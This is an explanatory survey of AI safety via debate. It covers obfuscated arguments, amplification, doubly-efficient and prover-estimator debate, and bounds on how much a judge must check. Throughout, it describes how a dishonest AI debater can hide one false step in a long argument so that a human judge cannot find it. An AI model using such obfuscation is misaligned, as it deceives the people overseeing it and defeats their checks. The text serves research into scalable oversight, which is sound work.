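Cross-examination doesn't help Bob here, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. Even if she states exactly what she means by every claim and answers every question consistently, he would still have to guess.

Bob could instead tell the judge that the argument is obfuscated and that one of its steps must be wrong. But if the judge accepts this, a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and another who says it contains an unknown error. If the judge checks a step, it will be sound in the correct argument and almost always sound in the obfuscated one.

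The judge could distrust long arguments in which every step has to be right, but honest arguments can also have this form. One tree in the honest examples for the physics questions already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement about a leaf was between almost 100% confidence and 96%. That difference matters because if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, all of them are right only about 29% of the time. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often has to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

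The judge also can't reject arguments just because they don't match how the debater reached the conclusion. An expert may rely on shortcuts that a beginner has no reason to trust, and so has to construct a different, longer argument for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar gap for AI systems, where a short computation that an AI can judge may become far too long when broken into steps that people can judge.

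One reader suggested that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would always work. For example, an experienced physicist might recognise a bad approach because similar approaches have led to messy calculations before. The physicist may be right without being able to break this experience down into steps a judge can verify.

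Bob needs to show the judge that Alice would have found an error in his argument if there were one. With RSA-2048, he may succeed, because checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring the number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof then counts against her, while his failure to find the factors is no surprise. So Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. The physics examples worried them more because they saw no comparable difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

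### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader proposed that both debaters write their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands. Each would read the other's argument and quote short passages during the debate. An honest debater could then find the contradiction or unsupported claim and show it to the judge.

Barnes replied that this works only if the debaters can write down the whole argument. For the tree of width 10 and depth 6, the judge could still read just a few passages, but the debaters would have to write and check all 1,111,111 answers instead of following only one path. Even so, Barnes thought that practical debates would probably work much like this.

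If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, this version of debate reaches the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur) instead of PSPACE. In MA, a powerful prover, Merlin, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. MA is similar to NP, except that Arthur can make random choices and has a small chance of making a mistake.

Barnes and Christiano think this limit applies to debate more generally when the honest debater has limited computing power. They had hoped that a model could use its own concepts to find the relevant branch without working through every node, but an obfuscated argument can be constructed so that those concepts don't help.

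They conclude that a judge can still trust an argument if random checking would find a flaw. Random checking can work if the argument is small, or if its conclusion remains true unless many steps are wrong, a property that later protocols use. If developers have the resources to check every step, they don't need an elaborate debate. Both debaters can write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can check them.

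Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't have arguments this small or robust. A human expert can often be justifiably 90% confident but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked each step.

### The same problem in amplification

Barnes also argued briefly that amplification has this problem. A person may divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and so reach a false conclusion. Without expanding the whole tree, people can't always distinguish such a decomposition from one that leads to the right answer.

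For example, a person might ask the model, for each of many small ranges, whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor in that range. "No" is correct for almost every range, so the model may learn to answer "no" every time. The person would then wrongly conclude that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factors, even though no single answer looked suspicious and no debater was dishonest.

In the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (January 2021), Shah agreed that obfuscation affects amplification. He was unsure whether it would matter in practice and thought that methods for making models more robust might help, but he wanted more research on how the two problems interact.

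Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano mostly expected developers to use something closer to amplification than to debate. They studied debate because it is easier to test with people, who need to follow only one path through the question tree. In her view, a winning dishonest strategy in debate points to a corresponding failure in amplification, so switching to amplification would not remove the problem.

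## 2023 to 2025: Rules for debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 game, Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always work out which subanswer is false. Real debaters can't always do this, and they lose to an obfuscated argument even when they know its conclusion is wrong. Starting in 2023, researchers asked whether other rules would let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing power.

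In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the honest debater be able to win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. They also require that the judge need far less computation than the honest debater. They borrowed the term "doubly efficient" from research on delegating computation to untrusted servers.

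One proposed use of debate is to train a model that drafts laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained great power in New York by placing a few key phrases in laws. The legislators who passed those laws didn't know how much power they were giving him. Having expert lawyers read every draft a model produces in training would cost far too much. Debate would instead set a drafter as skilled as Moses against an equally skilled opponent.

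### Human judgement as an oracle

Nobody can write down an exact rule for deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any yes-or-no question in one step and whose inner workings are hidden. A plan such as the caffeine review then becomes an ordinary program of T steps, some of which query the oracle. Supervising the plan directly could take up to T human judgements.

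Alice and Bob consult the box by predicting what a person would say, while the judge asks a real person. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so only they are counted. This assumes that the debaters predict people very accurately, and the researchers concede that it may overestimate their ability. They also leave open what happens when people answer some of the questions wrongly.

### Checking one line of a complete transcript

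The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks up the earlier results that this step uses and checks it, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose the plan has a million steps and Alice's final answer is false. Bob carries out the plan himself and compares his transcript with hers. Alice must have made a mistake at the first line where they differ, because everything that line depends on matches his own results. She can't obfuscate the mistake, even with extra computing power, because Bob can check each line himself and no transcript of correct steps ends in a false answer. If she is honest, every line passes his check.

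The same protocol covers questions that require Alice to find a plan first. She writes the plan with a justification, and the transcript includes a check of the justification. Developers would keep running these debates after training, but without people. Users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

The 2018 halving procedure also works for debaters with limited computing power, if the program is short enough for them to run. Alice runs it once and records every snapshot she might need. Bob reruns only the disputed stretch, which halves in length each round. The judge has more to read than with a complete transcript, because each snapshot contains the program's whole memory.

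### When people give different answers

Two people may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers yes only with some probability. Alice and Bob then go through the plan one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part.
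3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the plan continues as if the answer were yes. Otherwise, it continues as if the answer were no.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people and compares the share who say yes with her figure.

Suppose Alice says a person has a 0.75 chance of finding a clear flaw in a study. She draws 0.7 and Bob draws 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the answer counts as yes and the plan excludes the study. If Bob thinks 0.75 is wrong, he stops the debate, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of the people asked see a flaw.

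The joint draw deals with the problem of 100 heads in a row, which Irving and colleagues had left open. Alice has to state a probability of 0.5 for each toss and accept the result of the draw. She can't influence that result as long as Bob chooses his number at random.

Small errors in the probabilities can still add up. Suppose a plan succeeds only if 1,000 separate judgements are all yes. The plan always succeeds if each yes is certain, but only about 37% of the time if each has a 99.9% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. K is more than 600 in this example and about 10 for a plan that needs only ten such judgements.

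The table gives the resources each protocol needs, leaving out constant factors. S is the amount of memory the program uses, and l is the length of one question to the oracle.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Complete transcript, fixed answers | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Complete transcript, varying answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

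When answers vary, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so developers would repeat the debate and take the majority result. The majority of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. The protocol saves human judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The omitted constants matter in practice. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter proof might need far fewer, but "constant" means only that the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the plan. The researchers also checked a version of this theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-verified proofs, mainly to learn Lean.

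### The price of writing everything out

These protocols need a transcript in which a person could judge every step, and it may be far longer than the model's own computation. If the model needs 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, Alice has to write a million steps. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this transcript could be as long as the model's entire training dataset.

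*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for a question tree. The judge needs only one query, but the debaters must work through the whole tree, which takes about q<sup>d</sup> steps. For the tree of width 10 and depth 6, Alice writes out a million leaves. Doubly-efficient debate has the models do this work, which HCH assigns to people.

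Alice could write less by expanding only the step Bob disputes. She would write her 1,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and she would expand it into 1,000 more, for a total of 2,000. But this brings back the obfuscated argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the problem with a second oracle, which represents what the debaters can judge and may answer "I don't know." Alice can fill her first transcript with steps that get this answer and make one of them false. Bob can't tell which step to pick, so he has to expand them all.

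The post suggests letting Bob give Alice similar problems that he has constructed around solutions he already knows. For example, if she claims to know that a huge number has no factor in any of ten ranges, he could give her the product of two large primes he chose and ask which range contains the smaller one. If she can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt that she can solve problems of this kind. This works in some cases but not others.

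### Why the judge has to remain a black box

Interactive proofs can settle any problem in PSPACE with a single prover, but they don't avoid the difficulty, because they turn logic into arithmetic and nobody can do that to a person's judgement. The method writes yes as 1 and no as 0, replaces "x and y" with xy, and replaces "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but they also accept other numbers, such as 37. Suppose the prover states a false formula of degree 3, and the judge tests it at one of 101 values, chosen at random. Two different formulas of degree 3 agree at no more than three values, so the judge catches the lie at least 97% of the time.

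In a question about caffeine studies, however, part of the calculation is a person's opinion. A researcher can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but not whether it would have one if the first binary digit of its text were 37. The method needs mutually consistent answers to such questions.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Irving argues in *The need to relativise in debate* that results about debate should relativise. The single-prover result for PSPACE doesn't, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023. Nor does the PCP theorem, which lets a judge test a suitably encoded solution by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

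The 2018 theorem relativises. Its proof still holds if the judge's procedure H includes asking a person a question, because it treats H as a black box. The older theory reaches NEXP using two provers who can't communicate, but it also relies on arithmetic that can't be done with a black box. With a human judge, two competing debaters and cross-examination reach the same class. A second, competing debater can therefore fill a role that algebra has in ordinary interactive proofs.

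The requirement is a rule of thumb. Developers who can check answers exactly, by running code or verifying a formal proof, can use other methods. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a recent single-prover protocol that assumes extra structure in the oracle or the computation.

### Letting Bob give probabilities

Prover-estimator debate returns to a single path through the tree, but Bob no longer has to find the false branch. Alice, the prover, divides claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice chooses which to examine next. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described the first version in June 2025. Its main theorem contained an error, which three later co-authors found and fixed, and the corrected rules of July 2026 run as follows:

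1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw selects one combination according to Bob's probabilities. An agreed rule works out whether the current claim would be true in that case, and Alice gains or loses points.
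5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob's figures imply for it, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the bottom of the tree, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. The judge then answers the claim, and Alice gains or loses points.

In steps 4 and 6, Alice gains the gap between the result (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. If she said "about right", she gets nothing. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 90%. If Alice says "too low", she gains 0.7 points on average, before weighting, and Bob loses points for being inconsistent.

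The judge's verdict at the bottom has a weight of 1, and each round above it has 1/ρ times the weight of the level below, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Alice also gets a small opening reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum.

### A debate about three test reports

Suppose Alice has written some code, and the agreed rule is that it works if at least two of three test reports are correct. All three reports are correct, and Alice knows it. The tree has one level, and ρ is 1.5 for this rule. The judge's verdict therefore has a weight of 1, the round above it has a weight of 0.67, and the opening payment is 0.44.

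Bob can tell the truth throughout, lie at first and then correct himself, or keep lying. The table shows Alice's average points in each case.

| Bob's strategy | His probability that the code works | His probability for each report | Opening payment | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Lies, then corrects himself | 0.2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
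| Lies throughout | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In the last row, Bob stays consistent by giving an 80% chance that two reports are wrong, with each pair equally likely. But he must then give each report only a 47% chance of being correct. Alice picks any report and says his figure is too low. The judge finds that the report is correct, and Alice gains the difference. Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start.

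The increasing weights make this work in deeper trees. Bob may gain points from a lie for several rounds, but he eventually either corrects himself or faces the judge, and he then loses more points than he gained.

### When nobody knows which claim is false

Suppose Alice makes a false claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true. One subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Under the 2018 rules, Bob has a one in ten chance of picking the false one.

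Under the new rules, Bob gives the main claim no chance of being true and each of its ten subclaims a 90% chance. These figures are consistent because he thinks the error is equally likely to be in any of the ten. Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether his figure is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She gets no opening reward either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being true. She would have received the reward if she had admitted that the claim was false.

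Bob can win without finding the error because he can express exactly what he knows as probabilities. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program written as one enormous function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but the author and the reviewer may not know where they are. The reviewer can give low probabilities that its parts work without finding a specific bug.

In this example, if Alice knows which subclaim is false and Bob doesn't, she can pick it, say "too high", and gain 0.9. A reader raised this case under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Irving replied that the two debaters must be similar, and that Bob should have access to Alice's thoughts or context. The guarantee doesn't hold if Alice is a much stronger model.

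Another reader asked what happens if people consistently misjudge some kinds of claim, for instance by finding every gloomy claim improbable. Irving answered that a biased judge could corrupt the result even if the whole tree were expanded, so better rules for choosing a path can solve only part of that problem.

### How Bob could find his probabilities

With ten indistinguishable subclaims, the right probability is obvious, but in general Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. For comparison, if it rains on nine out of ten days when a weather forecaster says 90%, nobody can profit by always betting against that figure. Bob's probabilities must meet a stricter standard, because they must also be accurate within any group of claims that Alice can recognise.

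Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by correcting Bob repeatedly. He starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. If Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, for example by noticing that they are too low for short ranges, the procedure moves them closer to the truth. They show that a limited number of corrections is enough. Each correction uses Alice's abilities, so the finished Bob is a program of limited size that consults Alice many times.

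Nobody can run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

The proof's limit on Bob's size is also large. It contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is 64 for a width of 2 but more than a billion for a width of 10. Bob's errors must also be small compared with the points an honest Alice earns, which adds a factor of about ρ<sup>2d</sup>. The computation needed to expand the tree grows as q<sup>d</sup>, so the proof guarantees a saving only if ρ is less than the square root of q. If ρ is 4, the width must be more than 16, which makes the factor 2<sup>3q</sup> larger than 10<sup>15</sup>. The saving would make up for that only in enormous trees. A trained Bob might need much less computation than the proof allows, but the theorem doesn't show this.

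### Arguments that survive small errors

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on a stability condition. A step in her argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. The flawed version of the theorem used each subclaim's probability given the earlier ones, which the corrected version replaces with each subclaim's overall probability.

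Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of drug studies, two thirds of which find that a drug works. With 900 studies, 600 would be favourable, and about 150 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If the errors fall on a random 150 of the 600, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is wrong every time. The conclusion is four times as likely to be wrong as any one favourable study, so ρ is 4.

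An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false. Suppose Alice builds a tree of such arguments six levels deep, and all million leaves are true. Bob can deny the main claim and spread his doubt evenly across the leaves, so that he is wrong about each one by only one part in a million. Alice knows that he is lying, but she gains only a millionth of a point when the judge checks a leaf.

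The protocol then rejects a true claim, since it can't distinguish Alice's argument from an obfuscated one. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can defeat a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training rewards her for finding it. For mathematics, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters supply formal proofs for a computer to check and saving prover-estimator debate for less exact claims.

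Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. For the original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument is possible when there is enough independent evidence. But a judge then has to recognise whether the evidence is independent, which is the same difficulty that arose with the two witnesses in 2018.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She considered the stability condition strong because it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can easily be safe if it rejects both.

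That objection seems right. In the physics debates, an honest debater sometimes had only a long argument in which every step mattered, and such a debater would still lose. Barnes still saw hope that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that a better protocol might identify cases where debaters could quickly tell which branch contained any flaw.

### What the guarantee asks of training

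The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable tree, she can average at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> points per debate against any opponent by being honest. Whatever strategy she uses, Bob has one that keeps her average at or just above that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so she loses points by giving wrong answers.

With ρ = 4 and depth d = 6, an honest Alice earns at least 1/16,384 of a point per debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that developers would need on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> debates to get a useful training signal. That is 4,096 debates here, compared with about a million if Bob chooses at random in a tree of width 10.

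The result holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob finds the best reply to it. Bob has to go second because the proof constructs his probabilities to suit Alice's particular abilities and habits. If she changes her strategy, those probabilities may no longer be good enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he learns to answer her current strategy before she is rewarded for it. Otherwise, she might learn a lie only because he hasn't yet learned to answer it. The researchers also point out that developers could use Alice's average score to check whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments she can defend.

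The theorem also requires the players to come very close to this equilibrium. If developers want Alice to answer more than 95% of questions correctly, again with ρ = 4 and a depth of 6, each player's score must be within about 0.0000006 points of the best available. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim, and have a stable argument, on all but about one question in 1.6 million. Brown-Cohen and Irving thought the rules might be too restrictive for practical training if implemented exactly as written.

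Even then, the 95% is an average over the training questions, so Alice could still be wrong every time on some rare type of question. Li and colleagues regard this as one weakness and the Stackelberg equilibrium as another, because training is more stable when honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

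## 2026: How much checking is needed, with upper and lower bounds

By 2025, researchers had several ways to reduce the judge's work but didn't know how close these came to the minimum. Papers from 2026 give both upper and lower bounds, and the amount of checking needed depends heavily on what the challenger can do. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge may need to read only a couple of dozen bits. If the challenger can't tell which subanswer is false, the amount of checking depends on how many subanswers must be wrong before the conclusion changes.

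### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to decide it correctly, however the dishonest debater plays. The judge can read bits of the input and of the debaters' statements, and can use each bit to decide where to look next. The debaters may write as much as they like, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

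The bounds use circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the final output.

Path selection gives one upper bound on the number of bits the judge must read. Suppose Alice says the circuit outputs 0 and Bob says it outputs 1. If the last gate is an AND gate, Alice is right only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so she points to one she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Alice is right only if both of that gate's inputs are 0, so Bob points to one he says is 1. They continue back through the circuit until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit for each choice and one bit of input, so the total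 is at most the circuit's depth plus 1.

That is a good result for a shallow circuit, but a circuit with a million gates might be 1,000 gates deep, and the judge would then read up to 1,001 bits. A different debate takes far fewer:

1. Alice, who still says the output is 0, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the last gate, he can point to that instead.
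3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.

If the true output is 1, Alice can't write a record that passes. A record with every gate right gives the true output, so hers must either show the last gate outputting 1 or contain at least one wrong gate. If the true output is 0, she can write the true values, and Bob has no wrong gate to point to.

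Bob's choice of gate takes log<sub>2</sub>(size) bits to write, and the judge reads three more bits to check that gate, so the debate query complexity is at most log<sub>2</sub>(size) + 3. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to this bound. For 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

The debate is close to the complete-transcript protocol of 2023, with logic gates in place of human judgements. Both require Alice to write out every value. In the question tree of width 10 and depth 6, if every answer is yes or no, she would have to answer all 1,111,111 nodes. Bob could then name any node with 21 bits. The judge would read at most 11 answers, one for the node and ten for its subquestions, and would make one judgement instead of seven.

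### Why the judge can't read much less

The judge's first bit comes from one fixed place. The second can come from either of two places, depending on the first bit, and the third from any of four. A judge who reads k bits can therefore look in at most 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 places across all possible debates. If the right answer can depend on any of the n input bits, those places must include all n bits, so k must be at least 20 for an input of a million bits.

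Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who checks places at random and accepts a one-in-three chance of error does little better, still needing at least log<sub>2</sub>(n) − 3 bits.

For problems with small circuits, the upper and lower bounds are only a few bits apart, and raising the lower bound would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If someone proved that a problem in NP needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(n) + 6 bits, every circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates, because log<sub>2</sub>(circuit size) + 3 bits are always enough. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem in NP is about 5n gates.

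The main theorem states that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer an advice text of polynomial length, which can depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

To prove that every problem in the class needs so few bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a debate under the 2018 rules, whose judge runs a polynomial-time procedure on the transcript. Alice then writes out every step of that procedure, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that step. The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits can look in only polynomially many places, so a table of polynomial length can describe everything the judge might do and serve as the advice.

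The paper concludes that about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. This is slightly too optimistic, because the number of queries depends on the size of the judge's procedure. If the procedure needs n<sup>3</sup> gates, the judge reads about 63 bits, which is still very few. A person could check the disputed gate in seconds.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. If Bob can't find the false branch, he loses the underlying debate before the judge reads anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge's procedure includes asking a person questions.

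### A challenger who samples

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for a Bob who doesn't know which subanswer is false. Everyone agrees in advance on a simple rule for combining subanswers, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. She loses at once if the split isn't a valid one, or if the agreed rule doesn't turn her subanswers into her answer to the current claim.
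3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subanswers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. It becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

The calculation in step 3 uses sensitive blocks, which are sets of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them and right about the rest. Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument. Finding it is a linear program, a standard problem of minimising a sum subject to limits on other sums.

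Suppose regulators should approve a drug if its factory is clean and at least five of nine trials show the drug works. Alice says the factory is clean and all nine trials show this. The conclusion changes if she is wrong about the factory, so the factory needs a weight of 1. It also changes if she is wrong about any five trials, so each trial needs a weight of 1/5. The total is 1 + 9/5, or 2.8. Bob divides each weight by this total to get his probabilities, so he picks the factory about 36% of the time and each trial about 7%.

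If approval would be a mistake, either the factory is dirty or at least five trials are unfavourable. In both cases, Bob has at least a 36% chance of picking a subclaim Alice got wrong. If he instead picked evenly among the ten subclaims, he would miss a dirty factory nine times in ten.

No other set of probabilities would give Bob a better guarantee, because Alice could lie about the factory 36% of the time and about five random trials the rest of the time. Each of the ten subclaims would then be false 36% of the time, so Bob would have the same chance of finding a lie whichever he picked. The best chance Bob can guarantee himself always equals the lowest chance Alice can limit him to. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), a paper on the complexity of yes-or-no functions, credits Tal with the proof, which uses duality, a general property of linear programs. Li and colleagues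 also equate this measure with the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols can handle the same questions.

### Why a lie has at least a ρ<sup>−d</sup> chance of failing

The proof follows a false claim down the tree. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly.

- B can't be empty. The agreed rule turns correct subanswers into the correct answer, so if all her subanswers were right, her answer would be right too.
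- B is a sensitive block, because correcting exactly those subanswers would change her wrong answer into the right one.
- The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks a subclaim in B with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice's answer to the new current claim is also wrong, and the same argument applies at the next level. The chance that her answer is still wrong after d levels is at least (1/ρ)<sup>d</sup>, or ρ<sup>−d</sup>. If it is still wrong, the judge disagrees with her and she loses. Breaking a rule earlier doesn't help her, because she loses immediately.

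Bob never has to know what is in B, because his weights depend only on the agreed rule and on what Alice has said. He can use them even if he knows nothing about drugs or factories.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy

An honest Alice wins every debate as long as she can find splits that stay within the limit and can answer every subclaim. All her subanswers are true, so the judge agrees with her whichever branch Bob chooses. Bob also can't win by falsely claiming that her argument is too sensitive, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

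Bob's guarantee likewise holds against any lie Alice tells, even if she has far more computing power. In a single debate, he would do better if he knew which subclaim was false and picked it. But if he repeats the debate often enough, random sampling exposes a lie almost every time, so he could gain almost nothing by using another strategy. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both, apart from this small chance of error. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob has to adapt to Alice.

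The new guarantee also holds for each question separately instead of on average, so Bob has the same minimum chance of exposing a lie on a rare type of question as on any other.

Bob could be an ordinary program that developers trust instead of an AI model, because his part consists of a calculation and a random draw. The protocol would then be a structured random audit of Alice's argument, and would no longer need two equally strong debaters or an opponent with the right incentives.

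Bob's calculation can be difficult, though. With ten subclaims, there are 1,023 possible blocks to consider. With 99, there are more than 10<sup>29</sup>, so he needs a rule whose structure simplifies the calculation, such as a majority vote.

### Ninety-nine studies

Li and colleagues imagine an AI system doing a social science project. One of its claims is that a statistical assumption is justified, and people agree to accept the claim if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

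Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. She can be wrong about 16 of them and still have a majority of 50, so she must be wrong about at least 17 for the conclusion to change. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, which rounds up to 4. If her conclusion is false, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a paper she misjudged.

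If she says only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error can overturn the majority. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. The table extends the example to a three-level tree in which every claim depends on 99 subclaims with the same margin.

| Subclaims Alice says are true | Errors needed to change the conclusion | ρ | Debates per expected catch at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
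| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

The full tree has 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, leaves. With ρ rounded up to 4, it takes 64 debates on average to expose a lie once, and about 190 to have a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking 190 leaves at 15 minutes each would take a person about 48 hours, while checking all 970,299 would take about 243,000 hours. A person must also agree that each split is valid, which the comparison leaves out.

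Most of this saving comes from the wide margin rather than from Bob's weights. If he chose evenly among all 99 subclaims at each level, including the 33 that Alice says are false, a catch would still take only about 198 debates. The weights matter more when some subclaims are much more important than others, as in the drug example.

The reduction is also smaller than in 2018, when one debate was enough if Bob always knew which branch was false. Here, the number of debates still grows exponentially with depth, but with a smaller base. With 99 subclaims and a ρ of 4, the number of debates is roughly the number of leaves raised to the power 0.3.

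These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. At ρ<sup>−d</sup> = 1/64, a lying Alice may win 63 debates out of 64, so developers would have to reject her answer after a single loss. But if people misjudge 1% of leaves, an honest Alice loses about 1% of her debates, while a lying Alice may lose only about 2.5%. A single loss is then weak evidence that she lied, and telling the two apart would take several hundred debates.

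### When every subclaim has to be true

Sampling does not reduce the number of debates needed for a plain conjunction, a claim that holds only if all its subclaims do. If Alice says that all q subclaims are true, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ equals q, as in prover-estimator debate. The number of debates per expected catch is q<sup>d</sup>, the same as when Bob chose at random under the 2018 rules.

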